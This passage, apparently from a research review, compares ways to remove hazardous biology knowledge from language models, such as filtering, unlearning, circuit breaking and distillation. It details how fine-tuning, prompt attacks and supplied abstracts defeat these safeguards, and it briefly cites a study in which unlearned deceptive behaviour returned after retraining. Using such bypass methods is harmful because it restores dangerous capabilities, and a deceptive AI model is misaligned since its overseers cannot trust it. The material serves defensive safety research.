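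The largest test used a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At the same level of general performance, masking removed more biology than either a filter that deleted only articles labeled as biology or one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking also caused a slowdown equivalent to 5 or 6 percent more computation.

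In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled text. With filtering, the model would have learned from all of the unlabeled text. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but frontier models are thousands of times larger. The researchers say their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

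A developer has to decide on gradient masking before pretraining, because masking controls where new learning goes and does nothing about knowledge that is already elsewhere in the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested masking on a finished mixture-of-experts model, a type that sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The paper reports that masking alone, applied while moving knowledge into removable experts, still left a WMDP score of 68.4 percent after those experts were removed. It reports much better results with additional training steps and a final cleanup.

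Mistakes have less serious consequences under masking than under filtering. Missed documents do less damage, and the developer can keep the complete model from before the deletion, so one training run yields a version with the knowledge and a version without it. But the developer has to train again if it later changes the boundary of the hazardous subject.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning usually takes the form of a short fine-tuning run with two sets of text, one hazardous and one harmless. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is the usual point of comparison, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods. It works on the model's activations at a chosen layer. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out, RMU picks a random direction u in advance and trains the model so that hazardous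 text always produces activations close to a fixed multiple of it. In simplified form, training minimizes

L = average over hazardous text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over harmless text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activations of the model being trained on text x, and h₀(x) is those of the original model. The number c sets how far to push the activations on hazardous text, and α sets the weight given to keeping activations on harmless text unchanged. If the first term gets close to zero, the layer produces nearly the same activations for every hazardous passage, so the later layers can no longer distinguish between them.

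Later papers credit RMU to the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues. One version of that paper describes a related method, CUT, which pushes activations in a direction calculated from the difference between prompts that call the model a novice and prompts that call it an expert. CUT lowered one 7-billion-weight model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But that small average drop included a large loss on MMLU's ordinary virology questions. The harmless text in that run came from Wikipedia and did not indicate which virology knowledge to keep.

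Circuit breaking is a close relative of RMU. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also train on a harmful and a harmless set, but they do not use a fixed random target. For harmful text, their method makes the new activations as unlike the original ones as possible, in the sense of pointing at right angles to them:

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h₀, h)) + c₂ × ‖h₀ − h‖

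The first term applies to harmful text and the second to harmless text. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops training from pushing them past a right angle. During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value while c₂ rises from zero to the same level, which shifts the emphasis from disruption toward preservation. Training changes only a small set of added weights called an adapter.

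Zou and colleagues wanted to stop a model from giving harmful answers, whatever the prompt. In one model with 8 billion weights that already had refusal training, their method cut the average rate of harmful compliance across ten test conditions from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with almost no loss of chat quality. None of the conditions involved fine-tuning. The rates count only harmful answers, so they don't show whether the knowledge behind those answers is still in the weights.

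Both methods take little compute, and a developer can use them at any point before release and again later. Mistakes are also easy to correct, because the developer can return to the original weights and repeat the run with different text. This helps when nobody is sure which parts of virology should be removed from a model.

### Relearning tests of unlearning

Early evidence for unlearning looked good. Li and colleagues trained simple detectors on the activations of models treated with CUT, and the detectors recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts also failed against the treated models, although it had quickly succeeded against the original model.

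Fine-tuning proved a harder test. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on 10 examples of the removed material or on 1,000 harmless ones, according to *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026). That paper lists their work among several studies in which fine-tuning easily reversed unlearning, even with few examples or with text barely related to the removed subject. Text on other subjects can't teach a model facts it seemed to have lost, so in those cases the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Also in 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger asked whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. EleutherAI cites both teams' work among the studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid existing safeguards.

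Newer methods do better, but so far they mostly delay relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a standard unlearning method with a hardened version of it on WMDP-Bio. After relearning on only 60 samples, the model treated with the standard method reached 63 percent accuracy, close to what Li and colleagues measured for the same model before any unlearning. With the hardened version, accuracy was 36 percent, which is a large improvement but still 11 points above chance.

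*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) shows the limit of hardened unlearning, applied here to deceptive behavior rather than knowledge. On one model, hardened unlearning kept deception at about 4 percent after ten relearning examples, but deception returned to about 85 percent after 25. On a second model, the hardening still halved the deception that returned.

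Other studies suggest that some claims of robustness come from weak tests. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it covers prevented relearning of WMDP-Bio once testers tried enough training settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses invented facts instead of hazardous ones, includes a setting that recovered nothing from any model, so a developer who tested only that setting would conclude that every method was robust. Enough training recovered the knowledge under every method, and the methods differed only in how long this took. Even a method that resists relearning well may have other weaknesses. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a new method that resists relearning better, but its evaluation does not cover jailbreak prompts, and it warns against treating unlearning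 as a complete guarantee.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed work up to mid-2026 and found no method that achieves true forgetting, by which they mean a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted text. That standard is demanding, and even filtered models can relearn, so it is more useful to compare how much work relearning takes. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. The RMU model took 50 steps, the two filtered models took 325 and 350, and the masked model took 350. Selective masking therefore resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, though part of its resistance may have come from its slightly weaker general performance.

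### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If unlearned knowledge survives in a model's weights, one remedy is to train a new model by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) apply unlearning to the teacher, then train a student that starts from random weights.

An experiment in the same paper shows why the starting point matters. The team trained one small model on English and Korean, with Korean as the unwanted knowledge, and another on English alone. It then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. When the team fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while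 the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers but differ greatly in how fast they learn the unwanted knowledge. A developer who compares methods only by their WMDP-Bio scores would miss this difference.

Distillation into a fresh model costs about as much as training one. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a variant called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

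new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Distillation then repairs the damaged model by training it as a student of the unlearned model. The parameters α and β control the damage. When α is 0, the student is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1, it starts from scratch. More damage makes the model more robust but requires more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

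Those results come from small models trained on languages and arithmetic. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-weight model, UNDO slowed relearning, but MMLU performance fell by 4.88 percent on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too briefly, on an amount of text equal to 0.015 percent of the original training data. The student's robustness also depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU damaged the wanted skills more than another unlearning method did and removed less of the unwanted skill, and the student distilled from it was less robust.

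Many developers already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they can add unlearning before distillation at little extra cost. This would protect the smaller model but not the large one it came from. If unlearning misses a topic, the developer has to repeat both unlearning and distillation.

### When one round of fine-tuning defeats two safeguards

Refusal training and shallow unlearning both leave the hazardous knowledge in the weights, and fine-tuning can reverse both. An attacker who fine-tunes a model to strip its refusals may bring back the unlearned knowledge in the same run. The two safeguards then fail on the same attempts, so unlearning adds less protection than a reader would expect from its test score.

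Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 attempts get past the other safeguards, 800 through clever wording and 200 through fine-tuning. Unlearning failed 10 percent of the time in a test without fine-tuning, so the developer expects 100 attempts to succeed. If the failure rate after fine-tuning is actually 90 percent, 260 succeed (80 plus 180). If the weights were stolen, every serious attacker could fine-tune the model, and unlearning would stop 10 percent of attempts instead of the 90 percent it stopped in the test.

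How much the failures of unlearning and refusal training overlap depends on what text an attacker needs to restore the removed knowledge. If unrelated examples are enough, any fine-tuning run that removes refusals may restore the knowledge too. An attacker who needs a large collection of specialist papers faces a separate obstacle. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that its method held up better than others against fine-tuning on Wikipedia text but remained vulnerable to training on related biology papers. None of the methods it tested was robust to fine-tuning overall. Filtering has the advantage here because removing a filtered model's refusals does not teach it the missing biology.

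Li and colleagues proposed that a provider could also apply unlearning after a customer has fine-tuned a model and before the model goes into service, which is possible only while the provider controls the weights. Tests in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* support this. The provider can save the change in weights that the original unlearning produced and add it again after fine-tuning. This takes little compute, and it lowered WMDP-Bio performance even in models that had trained directly on the hazardous text.

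Even shallow unlearning may be useful on a chat service that offers no fine-tuning. It should be enough against casual misuse, but Shankar and colleagues warn that a systematic search for prompts may still draw out suppressed knowledge. A developer should therefore test unlearning twice, once under strong prompting and once after the same fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals, and use each result only to judge protection against that kind of attack.

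### Matching the method to the model

Document filtering is the best default for a model that hasn't been pretrained yet. It costs little and has the strongest evidence of resisting relearning. Selective masking is attractive if labels are poor or if the developer wants versions with and without the knowledge, but nobody has published a test of it near frontier scale. For a finished model behind an API, unlearning is the practical choice, provided the developer doesn't rely on it if the weights leak. If the developer already plans to distill the model into a smaller one, unlearning first is worth trying. Developers can also combine the methods, for instance by unlearning a topic that the filter missed.

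| Method | Latest point of use | Main cost | Correcting a mistake | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Before the model trains on the text | Under 1% of training computation in one published case | Retrain, or unlearn what the filter missed; further training may restore what it wrongly deleted | High: 325 to 350 steps in the Wikipedia test |
| Selective gradient masking | From the start of pretraining | About 5 to 6% more computation | Keep the full model from before deletion; a new boundary needs a new run | Similar to filtering, but tested only in small models |
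| RMU | Any time after pretraining, and again after later fine-tuning | A short fine-tuning run | Return to the original weights and repeat | Low: 50 steps in the Wikipedia test |
| Circuit breaking | Any time after pretraining | A short run that trains a small adapter | Return to the original weights and repeat | Low: several hundred steps or fewer undid earlier safeguards of this kind |
| Distillation after unlearning | After unlearning, before release | 60 to 80% of retraining at UNDO's strongest setting; little extra if distillation is already planned | Repeat both the unlearning and the distillation | Close to filtering in small models; less clear on WMDP |

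## Experiments that combine removal with other safeguards

The comparisons so far considered each removal method by itself. A deployed service uses removal alongside other safeguards, and only a test of the combination can show whether one safeguard holds where another fails. EleutherAI carried out such a test, *Deep Ignorance*, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It released the study in August 2025 and published a condensed version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

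The team pretrained models on filtered and unfiltered text, then applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous content, to some models in each group. They could then compare models with no safeguard, filtering alone, circuit breaking alone, and both.

### The models and the filter

Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half specialized material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer text. The team put more science than usual into this last stage so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for a filter to make a difference. The unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent on WMDP-Bio, so there was much more knowledge for a filter to remove than in Anthropic's test.

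The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers that the WMDP team had labeled as related to biological threats. A document that contains at least two of the terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier. The classifier's training examples included those labeled papers, general biology papers, and web pages that a larger model had labeled. They also included papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because hazardous knowledge appears outside journals too.

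In a test on labeled documents, the term list flagged 98 percent of the threat-related ones, but 56 percent of all the documents it flagged were harmless. That share is probably higher in ordinary web text, where threat-related documents are much rarer.

The team compared two main versions of the filter. The "strong filter" deletes every document that the term list flags, which came to 8.42 percent of the documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in the last stage. The "weak filter" does the same in pretraining, but in the last stage it deletes only the documents that the classifier also flags, which came to 4.96 percent. Even the weak filter errs toward deletion, because the classifier flags a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team repeated some of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

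EleutherAI's estimate that filtering took 0.83 percent as much computation as training covers both stages and the work of building the classifier. About half of that went into generating examples for the classifier, which a developer could reuse. The figure counts arithmetic operations and leaves out the term search, which needs only ordinary processors. Filtering's share was higher when measured in machine time. It occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 used to train a model. This may be because the GPUs sat idle during the term search. The share should fall for larger models, since the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

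### A test that rewards picking the longest answer

The team found a flaw in WMDP-Bio before it could measure the filters' effect. Someone who knows no biology can score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers. Three large language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when shown only the answer choices.

A WMDP-Bio score of 40 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything hazardous. For the same reason, subtracting 25 points for guessing, as in the calculation for Anthropic's filter, can overstate how much knowledge a model has left.

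To address this, EleutherAI dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. Instead, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

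Some of the 405 discarded questions did test biology. The strong filter cut accuracy on them from 73 to 49 percent, a bigger drop than on the 868 that remained. A model may not need the question to recognize the only true statement among four, but recognizing it takes some knowledge. The 868 remaining questions are therefore a cleaner test but probably also a harder one.

The filter might also have removed so many exam-like documents that the filtered models were simply bad at multiple choice. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap of about ten points between them remained.

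### Results on plain questions

The exact scores come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models. "LAT" stands for latent adversarial training, an addition to circuit breaking that trains the model to withhold hazardous knowledge while an adversary disturbs its activations. General ability is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 25 in the two middle columns.

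| Safeguards | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Answers scored separately (1,076 questions) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Circuit breaking with LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking with LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 58.0 |
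| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking with LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |

With this many questions, each biology score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so many of the differences between rows could be due to chance.

EleutherAI describes its best filters as bringing the model close to random guessing. That description fits the results when answers were scored separately: the strong filter removed all of the model's advantage over guessing, and the weak filter removed 84 percent. On multiple choice, the two filters removed only 42 and 50 percent. The filtered models may retain some of the material, or the cleaned-up test may still allow shortcuts. Circuit breaking did better on multiple choice, removing 75 percent of the advantage without LAT and 87 percent with it.

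Adding a filter to circuit breaking with LAT made no measurable difference here. Circuit breaking with LAT had already brought accuracy down to guessing, so a developer can't tell from these scores alone whether filtering is redundant.

For the same reason, the scores are weak evidence of whether the two safeguards fail on the same questions. If we treat the share of the advantage that survives a safeguard as its failure rate, the strong filter fails 58 percent of the time and plain circuit breaking 25 percent. If they failed independently, 14 percent of the advantage would survive both, for an accuracy of 27.6 percent. If circuit breaking failed only where the filter also failed, accuracy would stay at 29.5 percent. The measured accuracy was 25.0 percent, which is evidence against complete overlap. But for circuit breaking with LAT, accuracy would be 26.4 percent under independence and 27.4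 percent under complete overlap, and the measured 27.8 percent doesn't distinguish between them.

Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weak filter's apparent gain of 1.8 points comes almost entirely from one reading test, on which scores varied widely between models, so it is not evidence that filtering helps. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the strong filter alone lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and circuit breaking alone by 1.3, but the two together lowered it by 5.5. They also lowered accuracy on a test of everyday common sense by nearly eight points, so the damage went beyond biology. With LAT, the loss on MMLU was only 2.8 points. There is only one model for each combination, and another training run might give different results, but a developer should measure the side effects of the combined safeguards rather than add up those of each one.

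### What each safeguard did under attack

The two safeguards look much less alike once someone attacks them. The table lists which one held up better in each of EleutherAI's tests.

| Test | Safeguard that held up better |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt attack | Circuit breaking |
| Automated prompt attack | Filtering |
| Attack on the model's internal activations | Depends on the question format; both together did best |
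| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on threat-related papers | Filtering |
| Passage with the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Fine-tuning, plus the passage | Neither |

The prompt attacks are most relevant to a chat service. Filtering alone reduced the success of the simple attack, but less than circuit breaking did. Models with both safeguards resisted it well and did about as well as before on the other tests. This is direct evidence that a second safeguard can be worth adding to a filtered model even if attackers can't access the weights. The evidence would be stronger if the attack had targeted a working chatbot, where an attacker also has to get past a refusal.

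API customers cannot attack a model's activations because they lack access to its internals, but developers can use these attacks to find knowledge that a model holds but does not show. Filtering resisted the attacks better than circuit breaking with LAT when the team scored each answer separately, but worse on multiple-choice questions. The attacks did surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed in the other format. EleutherAI therefore suspects that they found general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than hidden biology knowledge, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

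Fine-tuning produced the clearest difference between circuit breaking and filtering. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not rise. A provider that offers fine-tuning would therefore have to reapply circuit breaking even after a customer's harmless run, but would not have to redo the filtering.

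For the hostile version, the team trained the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers over 10,000 steps. This was a demanding test, since the papers came from the same collection as the questions. All the models improved. The model with circuit breaking returned to the level of the unprotected one after a small part of the training, while the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model at the end.

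EleutherAI compared this with ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to recover such knowledge. The longest ran for 3,000 steps, and four stopped at 20 or fewer. Even so, the team does not consider 10,000 steps a large number and notes that better attacks than its own probably exist. The result is better evidence of how filtering compares with circuit breaking than of how many steps a filtered model can withstand.

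Combining data filtering with circuit breaking protected against hostile fine-tuning at most slightly better than filtering alone. One would expect this if fine-tuning first removes the circuit breaking and leaves an ordinary filtered model. Circuit breaking fails nearly every time against an attacker who can fine-tune, so the two safeguards together fail about as often as filtering alone.

### The open-book test

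Filtering removes facts from a model's training data, but the model can still read those facts in text it is given. To find out how much this matters, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of papers from the threat-related collection. EleutherAI instructed Claude to write questions that an expert could answer from memory, that a non-expert would find hard, and that anyone could answer easily with the abstract at hand, and to avoid making the correct answer the longest.

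Each model took the test twice, once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were included. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap arises because a model does best when it can combine a passage with its own knowledge.

Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking responds to the subject the model is processing, whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. It therefore addresses the most obvious weakness of filtering, which is that an agent with access to the scientific literature can look up what was filtered out.

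The team then both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, and no combination of safeguards withstood this attack. The fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and the abstracts provide the information that filtering had removed from the training data. The two safeguards fail for different reasons, as a developer would want, but one person can cause both failures.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can both fine-tune the model and give it text containing the filtered information. If an API provider doesn't offer fine-tuning, its users can only supply the text, and circuit breaking should continue to protect against that where filtering doesn't.

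The open-book test probably overstates the danger in giving the model exactly the right abstract every time, since a real search returns irrelevant, incomplete and contradictory papers. A filtered model may also be worse at knowing what to search for. But the test probably also understates the danger, because a capable agent can do more than copy one fact from one abstract. The test does not show whether a filtered model could combine fifty papers into a plan, or whether gaps in its background knowledge would stop it.

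EleutherAI adds that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model gives limited extra help. This is a good argument about single facts, but it is less convincing for an agent that can spend days finding, comparing and summarizing papers, because the agent helps by doing that work rather than by providing any one fact. A developer that offers such agents should test whole research tasks with search turned on, and should not use the open-book result to dismiss the risk or to conclude that filtering is pointless.

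### Adding false documents did not help

Training a filtered model on false information might protect it further, because someone fine-tuning it would first have to correct that information. Anthropic had earlier reported some success in changing a model's beliefs this way, and EleutherAI tried the method combined with the strong filter.

The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the threat-related papers. The first contained errors that would look plausible to a non-expert. The second replaced the content so thoroughly with school-level cell biology that it was close to nonsense. The team then mixed each version into the last stage of training.

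Models trained on the false documents improved slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test under hostile fine-tuning. The false documents did not help in the other tests, and they often raised scores on the threat-related questions, even though text with no correct facts should not be able to teach a model the right answers.

EleutherAI offers two possible explanations. First, the documents may have made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary, which helped them pick out likely answers to multiple-choice questions. Second, Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors were inconsistent and the models may never have formed a stable false belief. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent harm comes from the test. A more careful set of false documents might still work, but for now a developer has no good reason to add this step to a filter, and doing so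 would risk teaching falsehoods to users with legitimate questions about biology.

### Compression and the order of changes

Safeguards also have to survive the other changes developers make to a model before release. For example, developers compress most deployed models to make them cheaper to run. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of such changes, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. It combined unlearning with compression and with knowledge editing, which replaces individual facts in a model, and applied each pair in both orders.

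The experiments measured unlearning by the model's accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text toward a fixed target, generally combined well with other methods. The model's accuracy was 27 to 29 percent, close to guessing, when RMU was combined in the better order with either of two methods that delete a quarter of the weights, or with one that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Reversing the order changed accuracy by three points or less.

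With a second 4-bit method, GPTQ, the order changed accuracy by 18 points, and unlearning worked better when it came first. Another unlearning method, gradient difference, showed differences of 17 and 22 points when the team combined it with deleting weights. Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend unlearning before compression as a general rule, though they found exceptions. They suspect that compression changes how a model stores knowledge, which makes later targeted changes harder.

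Knowledge editing and RMU hardly interfered with each other. After batches of 50 edits, the unlearned knowledge stayed suppressed and nearly all the edits worked, whichever came first. Gradient difference and editing interfered much more. The success of the edits differed by 40 to 67 points between the two orders, depending on the editing method. The RMU result is compatible with EleutherAI's study, in which harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, because a batch of edits is a smaller and narrower change than thousands of training steps on Wikipedia text, and the two studies used different removal methods.

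A general exam may not reveal such problems. In one combination of editing and compression, MMLU scores were nearly the same whichever step came first, but the success of the edits differed by 24 points. A developer who uses unlearning to remove a topic should therefore repeat the removal tests on the compressed version that customers will use. Filtering should be less sensitive to compression, which cannot add facts that the model never learned, but Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not test filtered models.

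### The safeguards these experiments left out

None of the experiments above tested removal together with the safeguards of a real service. EleutherAI's models had no refusal training and no separate instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, although their last stage of pretraining included some instruction-like text. EleutherAI warns that they do not follow users' instructions and often produce repetitive text. No classifier screened inputs or outputs, and there were no accounts to monitor or suspend. The same paper includes tests on two small instruction-tuned models, but the filter had removed toxic text rather than biology text.

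The scores therefore cannot be converted into the number of harmful requests that would succeed. The facts that survive filtering may be the ones that appear in harmless-looking text, and questions about them may look harmless to a classifier too. The filter and the classifier would then miss the same facts, and these results would not show it.

The results also may not hold for larger or more capable models. The unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent on WMDP-Bio, well below the 72.4 percent that EleutherAI measured for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training. A more capable model might infer missing facts from the general biology that the filter left in. It might also make better use of a supplied paper, which would widen the gap seen in the open-book test.

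The pattern of strengths and weaknesses carries over best to a closed-weight service, because it follows from how the safeguards work. Filtering should still resist harmless fine-tuning in a larger model and still fail when the prompt contains the answer. The size of each effect is much less certain, and so is the benefit that remains once refusals and classifiers have stopped most attempts.

In the missing experiment, a team could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same instruction tuning and refusal training, place the same classifiers around both, and record which safeguards fail on each attempt. EleutherAI, which describes further post-training as valuable future work, has released 18 models, filtered and unfiltered, with and without circuit breaking. Another team could start from these and avoid pretraining, the most expensive step. A $476,000 computing contract covered all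 of EleutherAI's pretraining runs for the project.

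## Whether removal makes a model better or worse at refusing

EleutherAI's models had no refusal training, so its experiments could not show whether removing knowledge changes how well a model learns to refuse. Removal could make refusal better or worse. A model that has never seen hazardous text may not recognize a hazardous request, and so may try to help. But the removed subject may also stand out because it is unfamiliar, making it easy for the model to learn to refuse anything about it.

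The calculation of removal's benefit assumed that removal doesn't change how well the other safeguards work. In the invented example, 44 percent of the attempts that got past the existing safeguards also got past removal. Even if removal weakened the model's refusals, fewer attempts would succeed than without removal, unless the existing safeguards failed more than about 2.3 times as often (1 / 0.44). For an agent with search, removal stops almost nothing, so even slightly weaker refusals could leave the developer worse off than without removal.

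### Clean training data and weaker safety training

The evidence that removal hurts refusals comes from toxic and generally harmful text, not from biology. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. After instruction tuning that included safety examples, both a standard model and one with their full set of safety measures refused nearly every harmful request.

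Differences appeared after one more round of fine-tuning, this time on harmless math word problems. The model pretrained on unfiltered text then complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. However, their filter was so broad that it also removed sensitive but legitimate material such as history, so the loss of variety may explain part of the difference.

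Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding toxic text. They trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. The model with 10 percent 4chan text wrote more toxic text than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, but its toxicity was easier to suppress. A mild form of steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it writes, reduced its score to 16.3 and the clean model's to 36.3, while barely worsening general text prediction. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on the model with 4chan text (27.5 against 38.9), while ordinary fine-tuning left the two models with similar scores (37.6 against 39.3).

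The proposed explanation concerns how a model represents a concept. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. The paper measures the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. If Eᵢ is close to 1, any attempt to suppress concept i also disturbs some other concept. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare kind of data fell as its share of the training data rose. In the larger models, simple detectors trained on the activations recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the training data included 4chan.

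The evidence on attacks is weaker. Without steering, an automated prompt attack succeeded on 80 percent of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 82 percent against the model trained with toxic data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent. That difference of 7.5 points on 200 requests could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged general text prediction more in the model trained with toxic data. The study is good evidence that examples of toxicity help a developer suppress toxicity, but not that they help a model withstand attacks.

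### How token-level filtering works

Rathi and Radford removed a subject, medicine, rather than an attitude. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were too small to have dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and biology as a proxy for the closely related knowledge a developer would want to keep.

A document filter must keep or delete a whole page, even if only one paragraph concerns medicine. A token-level filter classifies each word or piece of a word in context, so it can distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus. To label tokens for training the filter, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They required less evidence for neighboring tokens, so that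 the label would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set.

The filter can treat the flagged tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but training ignores errors in predicting them. The model is not trained to write medical text, though it may learn something about medical words from using them as context. Token removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which keeps the word out of the input but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

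For the same loss of medical knowledge, token-level filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering. The largest models trained with token-level filtering predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token-level filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other subjects.

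When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made token filtering much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse token filters than those trained on labels for individual tokens. That should help with weapons-related biology, where expert labels for single words would be expensive.

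Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts activations on hazardous text, by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to recover, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the model with token removal 13 times as many. As models grew, all of them needed less relearning relative to their pretraining, but the amount fell fastest for RMU, so the advantage of filtering increased with size over the range tested. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might still learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

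Document filtering had only a small advantage over RMU here, but a much larger one in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues. A developer should therefore measure the resistance of its own filter rather than rely on a figure from another subject.

### Refusal training on a subject the model never learned

To test refusals, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests. They then tried the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the procedure three times.

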